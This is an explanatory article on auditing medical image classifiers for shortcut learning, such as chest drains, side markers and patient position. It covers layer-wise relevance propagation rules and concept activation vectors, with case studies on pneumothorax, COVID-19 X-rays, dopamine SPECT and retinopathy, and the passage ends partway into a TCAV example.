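# Layer-wise relevance propagation and concept-based explanations as tools for auditing medical image models

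## What an audit for shortcuts has to establish

A medical image model is a neural network that takes a scan or photograph and returns a score for a diagnosis. Developers train it on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its internal settings until the scores match the labels. Nothing in that procedure determines which features of the image the model uses. If most patients with a disease come from one hospital, and that hospital prints a tag in the corner of its X-rays, the tag predicts the label about as well as the disease does and is probably easier to recognise. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University said in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) that developers have "zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

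The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the diagnosis. An audit checks which features a trained model's predictions rely on. The auditor runs it on an auditing dataset, which consists of held-out images and any annotations they have. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for features that a model really uses. The wider definition given here is more useful for auditing, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the model uses the feature.

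Steinmann and colleagues trace some shortcuts to correlations that exist in the world and others to the way people gathered the images, as with the hospital tag. Models tend to pick up either kind when the shortcut is simpler to learn or less noisy than the signs of disease.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on an X-ray. A model can therefore identify many pneumothorax cases by detecting the tube. The patients it then misses are those who have not been treated yet, and their lives may be in danger.

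*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documented this in a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

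The overall figure did not reveal the shortcut because the test images came from the same source as the training images and had the same bias. The invented counts below compare two models on test sets of 1,000 X-rays each. One model detects only drains, while the other recognises the collapsed lung itself and is right 80% of the time in every group.

| Group | Same bias as training | Balanced | Bias reversed | Drain-only model |
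|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 250 | 100 | right |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 250 | 400 | wrong |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 50 | 250 | 450 | wrong |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 450 | 250 | 50 | right |
| Drain-only model, share right | 85% | 50% | 15% | |
| Lung-reading model, share right | 80% | 80% | 80% | |

The model that detects drains is useless, but it scores higher than the other model on the biased test set. A developer choosing between them by test score would pick it, even after collecting more images from the same hospitals.

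Real models come close to the invented one. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. Their network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.226 on images that broke it. To score so far below 0.5, a model has to rank healthy people with drains above sick people without them. Other causes could produce a gap between cases with and without drains, for instance if untreated pneumothoraces are smaller and harder to spot, but difficulty alone can only push an AUC down towards 0.5.

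The effect also appears in another dataset, CheXpert. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on CheXpert and tested them on 300 negative images without drains and a varying set of positives. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.847 when every positive had a drain and 0.767 when none did. Newer models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Kina and Petersen also tested MedImageInsight, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks), and its AUC still dropped from 0.899 to 0.640 when the drain pattern reversed.

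### Layers, activations and gradients

Explanation methods examine the network's internal calculations. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or a few per pixel, and processes them in stages called layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before it into a new number, its activation for that image. Units in early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers to larger structures. The last layer turns the final activations into the score for the diagnosis. Researchers often use the activations of one late layer as a compact summary of the image, called an embedding.

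A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to one number in the network, either a pixel or an activation. It is the rate at which the score changes when that number rises very slightly and everything else at that stage stays fixed. It describes only tiny changes, so removing a whole chest drain from the picture may have quite a different effect.

The cases that follow use two families of explanation. Attribution methods locate the evidence for a single prediction by giving each pixel a score for its part in it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the layers to the pixels. Concept-based methods test whether a named property, such as a drain, matters to the diagnosis score. The auditor supplies images with and without the property, and the method uses them to find a direction in the activations that represents it,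 called a concept activation vector. The method then tests whether the diagnosis score responds to movement along that direction.

Relevance maps and concept tests each provide information the other lacks. A relevance map may highlight a patch at the edge of the lung, but a chest drain and the air it is meant to remove can occupy the same patch, and the map doesn't show which of them influenced the model. A concept test can identify the drain but not its location, and it can only test for properties that somebody thought of.

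Both kinds of output can also be misleading. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausibility, or agreement with what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, or agreement with what the model computed. Only faithfulness matters for an audit. A radiologist would expect a map to highlight the collapsed lung, but a map that does so may be an accident of the method, and one that highlights the drain instead may be entirely faithful.

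### Four claims that audits confuse

"The model uses the chest drain as a shortcut" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim an audit has to establish is that the feature is in the image. Anyone who can recognise a drain can check for one by looking. For less obvious features, such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner, auditors can test whether a separate network can learn to predict them from the pixels.

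A stronger claim is that the model encodes the feature, meaning that its activations carry information about it. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the feature from the embedding. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) predicted patients' ages from the embeddings of models trained only to detect chest findings. The average error was between 11 and 12 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. So the models encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

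A model can encode a feature without using it in its predictions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, wrote that it "remains unclear how we can establish whether such information is actually used". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, addressed this question with 24 patient attributes and six models. For each attribute, they subtracted from the embedding whatever a linear formula could predict from that attribute, retrained a simple classifier for each chest finding, and recorded the loss in AUC. Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode at 0.774, lowered it by 0.018, the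 largest loss for any attribute. An auditor who ranked the attributes by how well a probe recovers them would therefore have started with sex, even though removing it had the least effect.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to that experiment. The subtraction removes only linear information, and a more flexible network could still predict sex from what remained, with an AUC of 0.97. The loss in performance also does not show that the model relies on heart failure itself, because other features of the image are correlated with it. Still, a separate check with nonlinear removal on five of the attributes gave the same ranking.

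The last claim is that the dependence is invalid, which measurement alone cannot establish. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes far more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma change the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. If a glaucoma model gets worse after a researcher removes age from its embedding, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, or the removal may have erased some visual signs of glaucoma because they resemble those of age.

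*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these two explanations. If age helps only because the diseased patients in the sample are older, removing it should no longer reduce performance once each diseased patient is paired with a healthy one of similar age. If aging and the disease share visual signs, removing age should still reduce performance. In PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs whose healthy subjects are younger than its patients, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but the drop was no longer detectable among 79 age-matched pairs. The test did detect a genuine overlap that Sharma planted in features from another dataset, so the null result in PAPILA is some evidence against an overlap there.

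Even a clean result of this kind leaves open whether the model should use the feature. Age is a real risk factor for glaucoma, and an ophthalmologist who takes it into account is not making a mistake. Whether a model that is supposed to read the optic disc may do the same depends on what the clinic wants from it and on what happens to a healthy 80-year-old whom it flags. Steinmann and colleagues note that the task determines which features are relevant. A drain would be a good feature for a model meant to list patients who already have one. Relevance maps and concept scores cannot settle this fourth claim, which requires a clinician or another domain expert.

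### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a problem

Once an auditor suspects that a model relies on chest drains, checking is fairly mechanical. The auditor labels the images for drains, splits the test set by that label and compares the model's performance on the two parts. Finding the shortcut in the first place is harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods for finding groups of patients on whom a model performs poorly. The methods differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know beforehand.

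An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This shows whether the model has problems with the listed subgroups, but it can't reveal problems with any that were left out. Reviewing the model's errors, which is how the drain was discovered, needs no list, but it depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern and can easily miss a rare subgroup.

The third way uses an algorithm for part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the similarity of their embeddings and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same procedure did not usefully separate X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral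 Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason to expect such failures. Training leads a network to ignore variation that does not help with its task, so a difference in image acquisition that harms performance may leave little trace in the embedding. Sorting patients by recorded attributes does not solve this problem, because nobody recorded the attribute in question.

Concept-based methods are mostly useful for confirming a suspected shortcut, since the auditor must name the property and find examples of it. A relevance map does not require the auditor to name a property first, so it can highlight an area of the image that nobody had thought about. Someone still has to notice the pattern across many maps and work out what it is.

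### What can serve as ground truth

Researchers need models with known shortcuts to check whether an explanation method finds them, but they have seldom done this check. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 179 used an explanation method and one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

The most controlled option is a planted artefact, a mark that researchers insert into images so that they know which shortcut the model can learn. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which they vary how closely the mark tracks the label. They add a mark, such as a watermark in a fixed position, so that it matches the label perfectly, then flip its presence or absence in a random share of images to weaken the link. They train a model at each strength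 and test it on images in which the mark goes with the opposite label. The fall in AUC shows whether the model learned the shortcut, which is worth checking because a model may not use a mark that is in its training data. Planted marks are more uniform than real artefacts. A real drain varies in position and thickness and overlaps the anatomy, so a method that finds a watermark may well miss a drain.

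Rebalanced retraining starts from a real shortcut instead. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, repeat images from the rare groups until the correlation in the training data weakens. In the table above, those groups would be the untreated patients and the healthy people with drains. An auditor can compare the retrained model with the original and check whether the explanations change as they should. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may still rely on the shortcut. Müller and Berens got stronger results when they combined rebalancing with methods that separate disease information from shortcut information inside the network, which suggests that rebalancing alone doesn't fully remove that reliance.

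A test set with a broken correlation, like the balanced and reversed columns of the table, tests the audited model itself, but it needs trustworthy annotations, which are scarce. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found only a small difference in AUC, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Some of their drain labels came from an automatic classifier, and when they inspected individual images, they found drains in three X-rays labelled "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups, so the small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

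### Audits without an explanation method

Some audits don't use explanations. G-AUDIT, a procedure developed by Drenkow and colleagues, examines the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and on detectability, which is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. On ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year of collection and the height and width of the original image scored highest on the two measures together, well ahead of age and sex. Image size probably stands in for the camera or the clinic, and it remained detectable even after the researchers had resized every picture. An auditor can use these scores to identify possible shortcuts, but not to determine what any particular model does with them.

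Other audits work on embeddings alone, which suits a hospital that buys a model and cannot inspect its internals. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods and benchmarks the 13 that need only embeddings. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods falsely detected one every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged patient sex, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to three to five out of ten. Most of this evidence concerns what the embedding encodes, and Kim and colleagues' result for sex is a good reason not to treat it as evidence that the model uses that information.

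## Relevance maps on COVID-19 chest X-rays

In 2020 researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists shortcuts as a major reason. Public X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers commonly took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections, such as lettering style or patient position, predicted the label.

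Nobody had a list of these differences, so auditors used attribution methods, which do not need one. However, the meaning of a relevance map depends on the rules used to produce it.

### How LRP divides up a score

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which divides a network's score for one image among the image's pixels. The procedure starts at the output unit, whose relevance equals the score. It splits that relevance among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Relevance is positive for evidence in favor of the class and negative for evidence against it.

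The conservation principle requires the total to stay the same in every layer. If f(x) is the score for image x, then

f(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels.

Conservation alone does not determine the map, since a procedure that assigned the whole score to the top left pixel would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues make this point and define LRP as a set of constraints that different procedures can meet. The auditor therefore has to choose a rule for splitting relevance.

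The basic rule splits it in proportion to what each unit contributed when the network made its prediction. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ. With zⱼ as the sum of all contributions to unit j, the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. The bias absorbs some relevance, so conservation holds only approximately in practice.

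The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 from one input and −99 from another, the sum is 1, and the rule assigns the inputs 100 times and −99 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

This keeps the shares within bounds and damps weak, noisy contributions, but some relevance disappears at every step.

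The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. With zⱼ⁺ as the sum of the positive contributions to unit j and zⱼ⁻ as the sum of the negative ones,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 passes on only the positive contributions. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 also passes on the negative ones, at half the weight. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1. The flat rule ignores activations and weights and splits a unit's relevance equally among its inputs.

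### The same prediction under four rules

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The hidden units are h1 = x1 − x2 = 1 and h2 = 0.5·x1 + x2 = 2, and the output is h1 + h2 = 3.

The output starts with a relevance of 3. Since h1 contributed 1 and h2 contributed 2, the basic rule assigns them relevance 1 and 2. The inputs x1 and x2 contributed 2 and −1 to h1, for a total of 1, so x1 gets 2 from h1 and x2 gets −1. Each input contributed 1 to h2, so each gets 1, half of h2's relevance. Altogether x1 has 2 + 1 = 3 and x2 has −1 + 1 = 0.

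The rule that passes on only positive contributions treats the output and h2 the same way. But at h1, only x1 made a positive contribution, so x1 gets h1's full relevance of 1 and x2 gets nothing. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for x1 and 0 + 1 = 1 for x2.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 1.375 |
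| Flat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

An ε of 1 is far larger than the values used in practice, but it makes the loss of relevance visible. The other three rules conserve total relevance exactly but assign different amounts of it to x2.

Suppose x2 stands for a hospital tag. The tag lowers h1 by as much as it raises h2, so deleting it (x2 = 0) leaves the output at 3. The basic rule gives the tag no relevance, but the positive-only rule gives it a third of the total because it counts the path through h2 and drops the one through h1. An auditor who took that third as proof that the model relies on the tag would report a false positive.

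### Why different layers get different rules

The basic rule works badly in deep networks. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace a negative sum with zero. In such a network, applying the basic rule everywhere gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. (In the small network from the example, the gradients are 1.5 and 0, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 0.) The gradients of a deep network change erratically from one pixel to the next, so the map looks like noise.

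Using the alpha-beta rule in every layer produces smooth, attractive maps, but they hardly change with the class being explained. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues mapped the evidence for "Bernese Mountain Dog" and then for "Tiger Cat" in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the two maps highlighted much the same areas. This is a serious flaw for an audit, since a map that hardly depends on the diagnosis cannot explain it.

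The usual remedy is a composite of rules. The epsilon rule is used in the fully connected layers near the output, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. It includes negative contributions, which matter here because these layers compare the evidence for different classes. The alpha-beta rule is used in the convolutional layers underneath, which apply small filters across the image and where the basic rule would produce noise. The flat rule is used in the lowest layer or layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the flat rule lets the user set the resolution of the map, which becomes coarser as the rule covers more layers.

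Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite on two large collections of everyday photographs by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the labelled object. The composite located objects and separated classes better than a single rule did. This measure assumes that the network recognises the object and not its surroundings. They checked this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the score more. An auditor of a medical model cannot make the same assumption, because the model may rely on a tag. In that case a good map should show relevance outside the lungs, and a rule chosen because its maps stay on the organ could conceal the problem.

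People often choose the settings by eye. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends α = 2, β = 1 for one network and α = 1, β = 0 for a deeper one, where it was more stable. Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021) used α = 5, β = 4 on brain scans in *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* because they found that it worked well. Two auditors can therefore produce different maps of the same prediction without either making a mistake.

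### A COVID-19 detector with and without the rest of the chest

If the shortcuts lie outside the lungs, an obvious precaution is to remove everything but the lungs from the image. In *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, Bassi and Attux (2022) tested whether this helps a model work on X-rays from other hospitals and used LRP to examine the result.

The training set had a flaw common at the time, in that its COVID-19 images came from different sources than its other images. The 396 COVID-19 X-rays came from a public collection gathered from publications, hospitals and clinicians. The 1,295 pneumonia images came from ChestX-ray14, and the 1,295 healthy ones came from ChestX-ray14 and two tuberculosis collections. The external test set contained 50 COVID-19 images from a hospital in Hannover, along with 50 pneumonia and 50 healthy images from Stanford's CheXpert dataset.

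They compared two models. The first was a DenseNet201, a standard convolutional network with 201 layers, which classified the whole X-ray. The second used a separate network to outline the lungs, blacked out everything else, and classified the remaining image with another DenseNet201. Both classifiers had the same training.

| External test, 150 images | Lungs only | Whole X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 74.0% |
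| 95% interval for accuracy | 69.5–82.6% | 64.6–78.6% |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| COVID-19 cases recognised | 96% | 88% |
| Pneumonia cases recognised | 64% | 48% |
| Healthy people recognised | 76% | 86% |

Bassi and Attux report the internal scores less precisely, saying only that accuracy was above 90% when the test images came from the same sources as the training images. This figure comes from preliminary tests for the lungs-only model, and from their earlier study on similar data for the whole-image model. Even so, the drop to below 80% on the external images is large enough to suggest a shortcut. The benefit of segmentation is much less certain, because the difference in accuracy is seven images out of 150 and the intervals overlap heavily.

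The external test also has a weakness, because all its COVID-19 images come from Hannover and all the others come from Stanford. The Hannover images were also obtained through the same public collection as the training positives. A shortcut that holds for both the training and test hospitals can still separate COVID-19 from the rest. Both models recognised COVID-19 far more often than pneumonia, which is what such a shortcut would produce, although pneumonia may just be harder to recognise.

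Bassi and Attux chose a ready-made set of LRP rules called "A-flat" for the maps because it gave more interpretable results. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) explains that the software they used applies the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and, in its "A" setting, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to convolutional layers. So most of the network passed on only positive contributions, as did the rule that gave the harmless tag a third of the relevance.

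With segmentation, almost all the relevance lay inside the lungs. This confirms that the masking worked, but it was expected because the classifier received almost nothing from outside the lungs. Without segmentation, the map of the same X-ray showed relevance both inside and outside the lungs, and the model gave the patient a COVID-19 probability of 46.2%, compared with 89.6% with segmentation. Bassi and Attux suggest that the relevance outside the lungs may reflect biases in the dataset and may explain the difference in accuracy. Their comparison uses one X-ray, and they did not alter the highlighted areas to see whether the prediction changed.

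Bassi and Attux also compared the maps with radiologists' Brixia scores, which grade the severity of COVID-19 from 0 to 3 in each of six lung zones. In three X-rays of a 72-year-old man, taken on his first, fourth and fifth days in hospital, the zones with higher grades tended to have more relevance, and the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose as the disease progressed. One zone graded 3 had negative relevance because the network associated it with pneumonia. They conclude that the model relies on the same signs as radiologists, but three images of one patient, all from the training set, are too little evidence for this.

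Segmentation may make a good model look worse. Bassi and Attux cite a study by Rahman and colleagues in which segmentation lowered accuracy on internal test images by about one percentage point. They suggest that the masking removed shortcuts that had been raising the score.

### Swapping the markers

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) provides much stronger evidence of shortcuts in this kind of model. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their detectors rather than the trained models, so DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical detector, a DenseNet-121, and varied it.

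DeGrave and colleagues trained their model separately on two datasets. The first followed common practice, combining COVID-19 images from the public collection that Bassi and Attux used with negative images from ChestX-ray14. The second was meant to be cleaner and took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain. They then tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

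| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Public COVID-19 collection and ChestX-ray14 | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two collections from Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when tested on X-rays from a different hospital. The Valencia model did no better. Its images came from one region, but the positive and negative images came from different collections. The beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the X-rays in the positive collection, compared with 4.7% in the negative one. Simpler networks had the same gap between internal and external scores. The gap also remained when the team counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what the labels meant does not explain it.

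To find out which features the models relied on, the team used Expected Gradients, a different attribution method from LRP. For each pixel, it takes the difference between the X-ray and a reference image, multiplies that by the gradient of the score at a random blend of the two, and averages the result over many references and blends. The team used COVID-negative X-rays from the training set as references, so a map explains why an image's score differs from the average score of those X-rays. The method needs no rules for individual layers, but users must choose the references. References from the other dataset produced similar maps.

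Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the corners and edges of the image, or the diaphragm. In one COVID-19 case, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

The team then edited the images, which the segmentation study had not done. They exchanged the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. For the negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from odds of about one in a million to even odds. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5. These results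 come from individual images and don't measure how often a marker determines a diagnosis, but they show that the markers and shoulders can change the model's output, which a relevance map alone cannot establish.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs' appearance in ways consistent with the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class from the originals.

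Their results also show that a model may pass an external test by using features other than signs of the disease. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the beam direction in images from new hospitals. The remaining AUC of 0.76 therefore does not measure how well the model recognises the disease.

### Brain scans and a plausible signal

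The same kind of map can also direct researchers to parts of the body that may deserve more attention. Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021) used LRP this way in *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*. A SPECT scan shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The tracer in this study binds to dopamine transporters, which patients with Parkinson's disease lose in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Doctors concentrate on the striatum when they read these scans, and the team wanted to know whether other regions contain useful information.

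An experienced reader had classified their 1,306 scans as normal or reduced, and they kept 300 for testing. They trained one network on the full scans, one on the striatum alone and one on scans with the striatum removed. The accuracies were 97.0%, 95.7% and 69.3%. The first two networks differed by only about four test scans, so the third network's result is better evidence of a signal outside the striatum, because its accuracy was clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

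Nazari and colleagues used a composite of rules, with epsilon in the fully connected layers, α = 2 in the upper two convolutional layers and the flat rule in the lower two. Software had fitted every brain to a common template, so the same point in two scans belonged to the same structure. This let them average the relevance maps of all correctly classified scans in each class and subtract one average from the other, which is difficult to do with chest X-rays. The striatum had the highest relevance, as it should. The maps of the network trained without the striatum highlighted five regions outside it, including the insula, a fold of the cortex close to the striatum.

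The team then measured the tracer in these regions directly. In the training scans, three of the five had significantly less tracer when the reader had classified the scan as reduced. In the test scans, only the insula did, and its tracer level separated the two classes with a modest AUC of 0.621. An earlier study by other researchers had already found the insula to be the most informative region outside the striatum. The maps were useful for suggesting candidate regions. A network could still use the other four in combination with other regions, so the lack of a significant difference in the test scans does not prove that the maps were wrong.

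Even the insula might reflect something other than the disease. The tracer also binds to serotonin transporters, which some antidepressants block. The team did not know which patients were taking these drugs, although a similar study had found no difference in their use between patients with and without the disease. The labels are another limitation, because they record how a reader judged the striatum, and fewer than 10% of patients had a later clinical diagnosis. The network learned to predict that judgement, and a region that helps with this may not help to diagnose Parkinson's disease.

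### LRP for vision transformers

All of these studies used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, the network computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, then mixes their numbers using those weights.

The basic rule does not fit this step because it assumes that weights are fixed after training, and attention weights depend on the image. Suppose that a patch contributes the value 4 with an attention weight of 0.5, giving 2. Multiplying each number by its gradient assigns 2 to the value and 2 to the weight, for a total of 4 instead of 2, which violates conservation. One solution treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value. Another gives half to each. An auditor who uses the first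 solution will miss the effect of a hospital tag that changes the prediction only through the attention weights.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also notes that the first implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the ordinary layers between them. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has rules for attention and for normalisation, the step that rescales each list of numbers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses an efficient form of AttnLRP. It runs one backward pass, as in computing gradients, but modifies the gradients at the attention and normalisation steps, then multiplies the result by the input.

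Relevance maps may also miss the effect of position. A transformer needs a code for each patch's location in the image, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier methods left out the relevance belonging to these codes. This could matter for a shortcut like the raised shoulders in the COVID-19 images, where the model responded to where a normal structure appeared.

Other work tries to make the maps less noisy or the method easier to apply. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) passes relevance only through the attention units it ranks as important, which gives a more focused map but could omit a shortcut that passes through the other units. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches the rules to the elementary operations that the software records when it runs a network, so users don't have to write new rules for each architecture.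 If an operation cannot yet distribute its relevance, the program defers that step. Much of this research concerns language models, and it does not settle whether the maps are faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that they can disagree with the effect of removing an input.

### A place but not a property

Whatever the model's architecture, a relevance map shows where the relevant feature is but not what it is, so it may not distinguish a chest drain from the air beside it. When a map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may be responding to a letter, the black border or the patient's shoulder. DeGrave and colleagues had to edit the images to find out which feature was responsible.

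Some shortcuts extend over the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, a popular public dataset of COVID-19 X-rays, with networks that were each built to respond to one type of difference. The networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast. Because both properties are also present in the lungs, a model that relied on them could produce a relevance map centred on the lungs and look sound. Keeping only the lung region would not remove these shortcuts either.

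A map also explains only one prediction. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek said that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". Averaging maps across images works when every image has the same layout, as with the brain scans. Chest X-rays vary more, and a marker that appears in different corners would fade in the average. This is one reason researchers have tried clustering the maps instead.

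## Named clinical signs in retinal photographs and tissue slides

Diabetic retinopathy suits concept-based methods because doctors already grade it by named signs. In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade a photograph of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels, should be the only abnormality at grade 1, while fragile new vessels appear only at grade 4.

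Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, examined whether a retinopathy model relied on named clinical signs. To do this, they introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) and a procedure for testing with them, called TCAV.

### From example images to a score

To test the concept "microaneurysm", an auditor collects a set of photographs with microaneurysms and a second set without them, often chosen at random. The auditor runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations in one layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, each photograph gives a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.

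A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of points, without changing the diagnostic model. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the weights form a vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the side with the concept. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the CAV.

Next, the auditor takes the images of one class, such as all photographs of grade 4, and computes the gradient of the grade 4 score with respect to the layer's activations. The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a very small step along the CAV. For an image x with activations a(x), a CAV v, and a function hₖ that turns the layer's activations into the score for class k, this sensitivity is

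S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v.

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. A positive result means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images in class k).

For a layer with only two units and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), five images might give these results:

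| Image | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
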